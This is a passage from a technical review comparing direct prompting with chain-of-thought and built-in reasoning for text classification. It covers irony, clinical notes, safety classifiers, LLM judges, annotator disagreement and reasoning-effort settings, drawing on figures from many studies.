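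| Model | Dataset | Direct, no examples | Direct, four examples | CoT, no examples | CoT, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SemEval-2018 irony | 44.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | iSarcasmEval | 32.0 | 42.3 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | SemEval-2018 irony | 85.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | iSarcasmEval | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 78.2 |

GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from reasoning alone and about a point from examples alone. With both, it gained a little over 3 points on each dataset. This is one of the more convincing results for chain-of-thought prompting on irony, because GPT-5.2's predictions with the direct prompt were not badly skewed. Qwen3-8B gained much more, but even with four examples its accuracy with direct prompting on iSarcasmEval was only 43.9%, so it was still labelling far too many texts sarcastic.

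These results conflict with those of Schmitt and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini did best on irony with several examples and no reasoning. But their chain-of-thought prompt had only one example, which was ironic. They did not test reasoning with a balanced set of examples, which might have prevented some of the false alarms.

### What the labels measure

GPT-5.2's scores on irony are far above those of earlier systems. The best of 43 teams in the original competition reached an F1 of 0.71 (Van Hee, 2018, *SemEval-2018 Task 3*). The organisers removed the hashtags they used to find the tweets, such as "#irony" and "#not", so that systems could not classify the tweets by those hashtags.

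Some versions of the test data may still contain such tags. Guo and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a larger model with an ironic tweet whose writer claims to feel at home among posh people on a train, then adds "#not". GPT-5.2 labelled it correctly and Qwen3-8B did not. Because the tag reveals that the writer means the opposite, this example is weak evidence of a model's ability to infer irony from context. It is worth searching these tweets for such tags before testing a model on them.

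Progress on iSarcasmEval looks slower. The winning team in 2022 trained several models on labelled data and reached an F1 of 0.605 for the sarcastic class. GPT-5.2 with direct prompting has an F1 of about 0.61, based on the recalls worked out above. It finds 94% of the sarcastic texts, but more than half of the texts it labels sarcastic are sincere.

Part of the reason may be that the labels record whether each writer meant to be sarcastic, so a false alarm can be a text that many readers would also take for sarcasm. The test set may also differ from ordinary tweets, because Abu Farha and colleagues asked people to write sarcastic texts on the spot instead of collecting existing ones.

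### Cost

Across its five datasets, Guo and colleagues' study gives the following averages for GPT-5.2:

| Method | Tokens per run | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 81,667 | 87.3 |
| CoT | 170,244 | 87.1 |
| Vote | 1,058,046 | 87.7 |
| Long CoT | 298,577 | 89.0 |

For this model, voting over several short answers gained 0.4 points over direct prompting and used 13 times as many tokens. A single long CoT answer gained 1.7 points, mostly on irony and sarcasm, and used less than four times as many tokens as direct prompting.

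Some of the apparent gains may come from fixing outputs that contain no valid label. With two labels, macro F1 cannot be higher than accuracy if every text receives a valid label. On SST-2, GPT-5.2's direct prompt had an accuracy of 94.5% and a macro F1 of 95.3, so some of its outputs were probably invalid. Voting raised accuracy by one point but macro F1 by only 0.3. Voting can discard an invalid output as long as the other samples are valid, but a second call to repair the format would fix the same problem at lower cost. The possible invalid outputs also make GPT-5.2's recalls in the earlier table less exact than the rest.

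### News topics and types of question

For comparison, Guo and colleagues included two tasks with more factual labels. AG News sorts news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. TREC-QC sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, place or number. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | News, direct | News, CoT | News, vote | Questions, direct | Questions, CoT | Questions, vote |
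|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.3 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
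| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

Reasoning helped all four smaller models on news but hurt them all on questions. Voting recovered all of Llama-3.1-8B's loss, which suggests that its errors varied from one chain to the next. Changes among the larger models were mostly within 3 points. They were even smaller on SST-2, where no model gained more than 1.4 points from reasoning or voting.

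Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks, such as sarcasm, than with objective ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the largest gains on sarcasm came from models whose direct prompts were badly skewed. The two objective tasks also differ from each other as much as they differ from sarcasm.

The errors on questions suggest that the type of label matters more than how subjective the task is. When prompted directly, a model classified "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "Human", which the dataset counts as correct. After reasoning, it answered "Description", which is sensible because the person asking already knows the name and wants to be told about him. For "What is the deepest lake in the US?", reasoning corrected the direct answer from "Entity" to "Location". But for a question about which US river people call the Big Muddy, the vote changed the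 direct answer from "Location" to "Entity". Lakes and rivers are both things and places, so reasoning about them can't show which label the annotators had in mind.

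## Results on clinical notes, harmful content and graded judgments

The results so far come mostly from tweets, reviews and headlines, where texts are short and a wrong label does little harm. Medical records are longer, a moderation system must raise few false alarms, and some tasks require a score instead of a category.

### Clinical text

In medical records, the evidence for a label is often scattered through a long, untidy text, so reasoning might help. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared direct prompting with zero-shot CoT in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using texts from health records, case reports and online consultations.

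Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest scorer, fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Prompt wording doesn't explain the losses, since four models tested with five pairs of prompts lost an average of 5% to 7% of their scores.

The averages also include tasks other than classification, such as extracting details from a record, answering questions and writing summaries. Answers and summaries are scored by word overlap with a reference text, so reasoning could lower those scores just by changing how a model phrases its output.

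Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models suffer larger drops, which is true of relative losses but not of losses in points. When they ranked the models by their direct scores, the strongest fifth lost 5.8% of their score on average and the weakest fifth 9.9%. In the paper's full results, the average loss in points was about 2.4 for the strongest fifth and less than 2 for the weakest.

For four models, the study compared results by the length of the reasoning, not the length of the notes. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% where its reasoning was shortest to 15% where it was longest. Scores from direct prompting on the same texts varied much less, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. The texts that lead to long reasoning may still differ in other ways that make reasoning riskier.

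Losses were smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the note. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. A clinical expert also found cases where a model treated a past illness as a current one.

*MamaReason* (2026) reports a better result for reasoning on diagnosis. It tests models on 217 pairs of cases, each an original and an altered version, and counts a pair as correct only if the model diagnoses both correctly. One fine-tuned model got 52.1% of the pairs right when it answered directly and 60.8% when it could reason first, up to a limit.

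### Catching harmful texts with few false alarms

A safety classifier usually gives each text a score, such as the probability of the label "unsafe", and flags those that score above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless texts that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect harmful prompts and responses, then tested it on nine datasets. It was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 76.9% without. But when they set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

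Suppose a platform receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. A 1% limit allows 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless texts. Applying the study's average rates gives these results:

| Method | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Flagged texts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |
| Reasoning, 1% limit | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Direct, 1% limit | 40 | 99 | 29% |

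The 80.6% accuracy comes from the default threshold, at which moderators would have to read about 1,600 flagged texts to find 77 harmful ones. If they can read only about 140, direct prompting finds nearly three times as many harmful texts as reasoning does.

### Why the false alarms are hard to filter out

Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1 even for texts that the model gets wrong, which can rank harmless texts above harmful ones. The threshold depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so extreme scores would not matter if harmful texts still ranked above harmless ones.

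Without reasoning, many of the fine-tuned model's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, including many of its errors, so a higher threshold could remove false alarms while keeping the clearest harmful texts. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the model was wrong. Chegini and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning after each token to see how the score changed. For one harmless text, the probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The reasoning has often stated a conclusion by the time it ends, so the final score no longer reflects the chance that the model could have reached the other label through different reasoning.

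The 26-point gap in recall is the largest average gap in the study's safety tests. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model's recall was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, also without safety fine-tuning, direct prompting was ahead by 2 to 12 points. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have caused most of Llama's gap.

The best method also depends on the false-alarm limit. Lynx-8B is trained to detect hallucinations, which here means answers that a source document doesn't support. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was 46.5% without reasoning and 35.4% with it. Recall was almost equal at 3%, and at 15% it was 71.6% without reasoning and 77.9% with it.

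Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 is a poor substitute for the label's probability. On several datasets, recall was zero at the 1% limit, probably because the model gave too many texts the same round number. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped more. On one dataset, this raised the recall of QwQ-32B, a model with built-in reasoning, from 21.5% to 40.1%, although direct answers still did better.

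Another option is to average the scores with and without reasoning. In hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, this matched or beat the better of the two methods. It was less reliable for safety, where Qwen2.5-32B had an average recall of 33.0% with the combined score and 36.1% with direct prompting alone.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found the same extreme scores in moderation models at Meta. They propose sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the label's probability across them. This takes as much compute as a vote but keeps the probability from each sample.

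### Combining facts from a document

Chegini and colleagues also found some clear gains from reasoning. In their hallucination tests, the model reads a question, a document and an answer, then decides whether the document supports the answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, in per cent. "Recall" is the share of unsupported answers the model detects at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoning |
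|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 59.6 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| FinanceBench | 61.4 | 79.4 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| CovidQA | 88.1 | 92.3 | 58.8 | 74.4 |
| HaluEval | 84.7 | 84.6 | 63.2 | 34.6 |
| PubMedQA | 85.8 | 82.1 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| RAGTruth | 82.9 | 82.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |

DROP questions about a passage require operations such as counting or subtraction, and FinanceBench asks about company finances. To check an answer, the model often has to find several facts and redo a calculation, so these gains of 16 and 18 points fit the earlier results on maths. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to 50% on both datasets, the level expected from guessing, with or without reasoning. This suggests that written steps help only if the model can carry them out.

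On CovidQA, reasoning improved recall at the strict limit as well as accuracy, so it doesn't always make errors harder to filter out. But on DROP, recall stayed below 5% despite the large gain in accuracy.

In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models combine evidence to sort astronomical detections into five classes. Turning on extended reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model. The task involves more than text, however, so the gains may not carry over to classifying documents.

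### Labels that follow from written rules

Moderation policies often contain exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating posts with images, separates rules about content from conditions about purpose and context. A policy might ban violent content but allow it, perhaps with an age restriction, when the person posting it condemns the violence. The model has to check each condition and combine the results, much as it does in the legal and moral tasks on which Sprague and colleagues found gains.

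Liu and colleagues at Meta use a prompt that lists content policies as numbered steps, asks the model to work through them, and requires an answer for each policy as well as a final decision. A reviewer can then see which policy the post breaks, according to the model.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers and training favours those that earn the highest reward. In these experiments, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands, and it substantially improved performance on tasks that require applying complex policies. But this comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributes.

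One finding by Liu and colleagues suggests that the models did not need much of their reasoning. When the reward depended only on the final label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some explanations became practically empty. Accuracy also soon stopped improving, so they added rewards for the quality of the reasoning.

The policy text can make a large difference. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that more detailed policy instructions brought the models' decisions closer to human judgment. As with label definitions, a fair test of reasoning should include the full policy in both the prompt that asks for reasoning and the one that doesn't.

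### Scores instead of categories

Some tasks require a grade, such as the severity of a complaint from 1 to 5. Because grades have an order, a user can average them by multiplying each grade by its probability and adding the results. Most research on this concerns language models used as judges to score other models' answers.

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. For the first, it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%. For the second, it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first answer ranks higher. If the judge reasons before scoring and concludes that each answer deserves a 7, almost all the probability moves to that score and the averages are nearly equal.

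Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect on pairs of answers where the preferred one was known. Reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The next table shows how often each judge gave the preferred answer the higher score on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. The judges scored each answer separately, and ties count as half correct.

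| Judge | Most likely score, direct | Most likely score, reasoning | Average, direct | Average, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 64.6 |

For every judge, averaging without reasoning worked best. With the most likely score, reasoning improved GPT-4o's results by a point and lowered those of the three smaller judges by about 2 points. With the average score, reasoning lowered the smaller judges' results by 7 to 11 points. Across all the scoring tests that used averages, direct prompting beat reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

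Much of the benefit of averaging comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both items in 17% of pairs. On those pairs, comparing the average scores gave the right answer 72% of the time.

The smaller judges often did better with reasoning when they chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench. Prometheus-2-7B improved from 33.4% to 75.4% on another dataset, but 33.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the direct prompt had probably failed in some other way.

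Wang and colleagues used one chain of thought for each judgment. Averaging scores over several chains might restore some of the lost spread, but they did not test this.

### Labels on which annotators disagree

People often disagree about which emotion or moral value a text expresses. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested six models from the Llama and GPT families on seven groups of emotions and six moral values, such as care and loyalty. Experts wrote the reasoning for the solved examples. Reasoning greatly improved the smallest model on emotions but helped little otherwise. The study used only 100 test texts per dataset, so it could have missed gains of several points.

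The researchers also scrambled the solved examples so that the texts, reasoning and labels no longer matched. With the correct examples, the larger models' answers were closer to their answers with the scrambled examples than to the annotators' labels. These models seem to have relied on what they had already learned about anger or loyalty rather than on the examples. Reviewers still judged at least 90% of the reasoning sensible for the two stronger models they checked.

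Later studies tested whether models can predict disagreement among annotators. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the proportion of annotators who would choose a label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Chain-of-thought prompting made the estimates of ordinary chat models more accurate in 72% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts.

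Chain-of-thought prompting also helped on texts where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority. For chatbot preferences, it reduced the average error from 27 percentage points to 20 when the prompt had no solved examples. Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt included five examples. Even an average error of 20 points is worse than always answering 50%, which would be wrong by at most 17 points on these texts. Models with built-in reasoning had larger average errors on the disputed texts than chat models with chain-of-thought prompting.

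Ni and colleagues also compared asking the model for the proportion with sampling ten labels and using the vote share. In 95% of comparisons, asking was better at identifying texts that people disagree about, although sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. A model can give the same label all ten times even when readers are evenly split.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models with built-in reasoning on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. Reasoning brought the models' label probabilities slightly closer to the human proportions in 19 of 21 cases, sometimes even when accuracy fell. The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by the others. The reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but on one dataset the model using it accounted for 83% of the variation in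 how closely the probabilities matched people's labels.

Much of the reasoning's effect on accuracy appeared only in its last tenth, where a model usually states its conclusion, so the second model may have done little more than copy that conclusion. This could also explain why the prompts in Ni and colleagues' study worked better for chat models. The answer in those prompts was a proportion of annotators, so the reasoning could discuss why people might disagree instead of settling on one label.

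## Models that reason before answering by default

In most of the experiments so far, the wording of the prompt determined whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Many current models are trained to reason regardless of the prompt. Users control the amount of reasoning in these models' settings, and a prompt that asks only for a label may no longer be direct prompting.

### Trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to imitate explanations from its training text without changing the model itself. Built-in reasoning comes from further training, often reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons, answers and receives a reward for a good answer. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its V3 model. Developers also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a reasoning model's output.

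The reasoning text comes before the label and can influence it, as with prompted reasoning, but is usually longer. OpenAI puts its length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, depending on the problem.

The user often can't read the reasoning. OpenAI charges for it as output but returns only an optional summary. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes two reasons the company gave for hiding it: the model can reason about policy rules without exposing text that breaks them, and competitors can't train on it. A user who has only a summary can't run the earlier test of replacing a statement in the reasoning with its negation.

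### Settings in late 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, now in its legacy documentation, divided the company's models into those that reason and those that don't. Newer models combine the two and have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though some models lack the lowest ones. The table shows what developers can do through the API, the interface that programs use to send text to a model.

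| Model | Can reasoning be switched off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Not listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Before the answer, but not between uses of tools | High |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Medium |

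The Claude app is stricter than this. Its users can lower the effort but can't switch reasoning off for any of the four Claude models in the table, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Google's Gemini models also reason. *AstroAlertBench* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning set to high.

The strongest models therefore have no direct-prompting baseline. A user can compare low and high reasoning effort on GPT-6.2 Astra but can't see how it would label the same texts without reasoning.

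Reasoning also removes some of the controls used by the methods in earlier sections. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". Anyone who wants to set a threshold on a label's probability therefore needs a model that accepts "none", such as GPT-6 Luna. Voting still works with reasoning on, but the user can't adjust how much the samples vary.

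Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on output length, so a model can reach the limit before it gives a label. The user still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models, far more than the caps suggested earlier for prompted reasoning.

### Whether to ask for steps

OpenAI advised against adding "think step by step" to prompts for its o-series reasoning models, which it introduced in 2024. As The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* explains, these models already produce a chain of thought, and OpenAI recommended short prompts with only high-level guidance.

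OpenAI's newer guide to reasoning models similarly recommends giving a clear goal, firm constraints and an exact output format, without scripting every intermediate step. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI makes an exception when the exact steps matter, as they might when applying a moderation policy with ordered exceptions. Label definitions count as constraints, so this advice gives no reason to leave them out.

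Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. It recommends changing the effort level first, because a phrase's effect depends on its exact wording.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two instructions in *OptimalThinkingBench*, using Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. On simple questions, "Let's think step-by-step" made the reasoning 10% longer, and average accuracy went from 96.7% to 96.4%. Telling the models not to overthink shortened the reasoning by 23% with no change in accuracy. On hard problems, the same instruction lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. For labelling short texts, asking for steps seems to lengthen the reasoning with little benefit.

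OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested little or no reasoning for classification. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of the "none" setting, and Anthropic recommended low effort for simple classification tasks in its guide to the older Claude Opus 4.5. These recommendations are about speed and cost, and neither guide gives accuracy figures to support them.

### Switching reasoning on in the same model

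The largest test on sentiment is *Task Complexity Matters*, by Donghao Huang and Zhaoxia Wang (February 2026). It compares 12 pairs of models, one of each pair with reasoning and one without, on three datasets and with seven numbers of solved examples, from none to 50, for a total of 504 configurations. The prompts ask for a label and an explanation, and the solved examples put the label first, so any explanation should come too late to affect the label.

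The 12 pairs mix two kinds of comparison. In seven of them, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The table gives the changes for these seven in F1 points. They cover four sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of IBM's Granite 3.3, and Magistral 24B from the French company Mistral.

| Dataset | Labels | Average change, no examples | Range, no examples | Average change, best number of examples | Comparisons improved | Times slower, no examples |
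|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +2.1 | −0.3 | 9 of 14 | 2.5–12.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −10.2 to +12.2 | −3.0 | 6 of 14 | 1.8–20.0 |
| GoEmotions | 27 | +4.3 | −6.1 to +16.0 | +3.4 | 12 of 14 | 5.3–25.7 |

Each model contributes two comparisons per dataset, one without examples and one with whatever number of examples worked best in each mode.

On IMDB, reasoning made almost no difference to F1 and took several times as long. On Amazon reviews, it helped some models and hurt others by large amounts. It helped consistently only on GoEmotions, where the only two losses were from the smallest model, Granite 3.3 2B. Magistral gained 16 points there, starting from the lowest score of the seven models (22.0). With examples, its gain shrank to 8.8 points and it took 54 times as long to answer.

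Solved examples raised scores more than reasoning did. On Amazon reviews, examples without reasoning raised the average score from 73.3 to 82.8, while reasoning without examples raised it to only 73.8. On GoEmotions, examples alone raised it from 32.5 to 38.3, and examples with reasoning raised it to 41.7. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of examples, because Huang and Wang picked the best of the seven settings after seeing the scores.

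### The 20-point loss

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning can lower performance on two-label tasks by up to 19.9 points. That figure comes from comparing two different models on IMDB without examples in the prompt, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9. In the other four pairs, the reasoning model was a distilled version of a Llama or Qwen model. Distillation changes a model's parameters, so it could lower a score even if the reasoning did no harm.

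R1 was marked wrong on a fifth of the film reviews, probably because of the labels or format it used rather than because it misread them. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored 99.3, the same as V3. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model of this size to recognise a favourable review, but they do show it the exact labels and format to use. They would fix the problem if R1 had answered "mixed" or put its label where the script didn't check. Huang and Wang don't report how many outputs were invalid, so this is a guess.

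Format failures would also explain why the 84 IMDB runs without reasoning average only 91.5, with a standard deviation of 20.8, even though every individual score listed is above 94. Half a dozen runs with an F1 of around 20 would produce both figures. Random guessing would score about 50, so those runs must have failed in some way other than misjudging reviews. One possible cause is length, since 50 full-length film reviews make a very long prompt and some software cuts off text that doesn't fit.

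Without R1, the average loss on IMDB in the second kind of comparison falls from 5.9 points to 2.4, but all four distilled models scored lower than their originals both with and without examples. This may be a good reason to avoid distilled reasoning models for simple labelling. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of switching reasoning on in a model that supports both modes.

### Number of labels or something else

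Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of labels grows. Their combined averages fit this conclusion. Reasoning lowers F1 by 4.8 points with two labels and 3.6 with five, and raises it by 2.0 with 27. But these averages pool both kinds of comparison and include the runs that seem to have failed. When Huang and Wang switched reasoning on within one model, the benefit did not rise steadily with the number of labels. Reasoning helped in 64% of comparisons with two labels, 43% with five and 86% with 27.

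The datasets also differ in more than the number of labels. IMDB consists of long film reviews, Amazon of product reviews, and GoEmotions of short Reddit comments. The Amazon labels form a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, while most of the 27 emotions have no natural order. Without reasoning or examples, the seven models average about 97 on IMDB but only 32 on GoEmotions, so there is far more room to improve on GoEmotions.

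Huang and Wang argue that domain is unlikely to be the main cause because the pattern holds across seven model families. But every family was tested on the same three datasets, so agreement between families doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the number of labels or from some other difference between the datasets. A better test would keep the texts fixed and change only the labels, for example by grouping the 27 emotions into positive, negative and neutral.

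Their explanation for the gain on emotions is still plausible. Telling disappointment from sadness requires attention to small contextual cues, and reasoning lets the model compare them. On clearly positive film reviews, they saw models focus on a minor fault, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change the label because of it. The on-off results suggest that this rarely affects the score on IMDB.

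### Choosing the better of two answers

Built-in reasoning did much better in a different two-label task. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers to a request, using the RewardBench pairs described earlier and showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in per cent and its computation relative to a plain prompt without reasoning.

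| Category | Plain prompt | Several answers combined | Seven examples | Scoring guide | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 60.1 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Maths and code | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 96.1 |
| Average computation | 1 | 3 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, mostly on maths, code and the harder chat pairs. These require the model to compare two long answers, which is closer to the document-checking tasks in the previous section than to labelling a tweet. Such a large gain on a task with only two labels suggests that the number of labels doesn't determine whether reasoning helps.

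The safety results support giving the model better criteria first. The scoring guide, which included a definition of a good refusal and a warning against refusing harmless requests, improved accuracy by 11 points, compared with 3.5 for reasoning. The 1.7B model gained 13 points from the guide and almost nothing from reasoning. The main results don't include a run with both the guide and reasoning. The guide didn't help the smallest model (0.6B), whose accuracy on safety stayed below 50% with either method.

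Reasoning also made the 4B model's choices less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, its choice stayed the same 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. With reasoning, it was also less likely to change its choice when the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers.

The extra computation looks small compared with Huang and Wang's delays, partly because Jayarao and colleagues count arithmetic operations, not time. Their count includes the operations for reading the two answers, which the model does in either mode. Because a model writes one token at a time, a modest increase in arithmetic can still mean a much longer wait.

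### Simple questions

If built-in reasoning often led models to abandon correct answers, they should be less accurate on simple questions when reasoning is on. OptimalThinkingBench includes 1,460 such questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre, and reports both accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens. The table shows four models that can run with or without reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Average reasoning tokens |
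|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

All four models became more accurate, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe the results as overthinking without better performance. Using 1,500 tokens to gain 2 points is still wasteful. The benchmark includes examples in which a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. The researchers picked these from 128 responses per model to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

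The questions are factual and have agreed answers. Llama-4-Maverick wrote most of them, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if the same model then gave the matching answer all eight times. This removes the disputed cases that make up much of sentiment and irony classification, where reasoning can lead a model to a defensible label that the annotators didn't choose.

Adding irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions led the models to write about 42 more reasoning tokens per option. A long list of labels may therefore lengthen the reasoning even if most of the labels obviously don't apply.

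### Five classes of astronomical event

*AstroAlertBench* (2026) is the newest of these on-off comparisons, and the previous section reported its gains for three large models. Each item combines three small telescope images with a table of measurements, and the model classifies the detection as a supernova, an active galaxy, a variable star, an asteroid or a false detection. Its five on-off pairs together show how easily truncated answers can distort a result.

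| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Change in points | Usable outputs with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.7 | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | +9.3 | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | +7.4 | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | +1.2 | 967 of 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | −13.9 | 317 of 1,500 |

The smallest model did worse with reasoning on mainly because its reasoning often ran past the limit of 20,000 tokens, and only about a fifth of its outputs contained a usable answer. The researchers call the 35B model's result a tie, but a third of its outputs were also unusable. About 41% of its usable outputs were correct, compared with 26% with reasoning off. The texts it finished may have been easier, so the true effect is unclear.

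Even with reasoning switched off, the models had to write down their evidence, their leading interpretation and an alternative before choosing a class. The comparison is therefore between a short prompted rationale alone and the same rationale preceded by built-in reasoning. The large models' gains from built-in reasoning are in addition to any benefit from the prompted rationale.

The gains were uneven across classes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 3% of asteroids with reasoning off and 57% with it on, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement. Qwen3.5-397B went from 17% to 81% on asteroids but fell from 57% to 18% on supernovae. No model recognised more than 8% of active galaxies in either mode, and the best four models labelled more than 90% of them as variable stars. As with neutral sentences, reasoning changed how models separated some classes but not others.

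Reasoning also made Opus's ratings of its own rationales less useful. With reasoning off, it was right 53% of the time when it rated its rationale highly and 39% when it didn't. With reasoning on, both figures were about 60%, so the ratings would no longer help a user choose which items to send to a person.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are no longer their developers' newest models. Zhang and Yu's October 2026 test, described earlier, used current models and found small losses from prompted reasoning on sentiment classification, but it varied the prompt and not the effort level. If the 11 tokens per answer reported for GPT-6 Luna in that test count only visible output, they don't show whether the model reasoned, since it reasons at medium effort by default.

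### Voting over long answers

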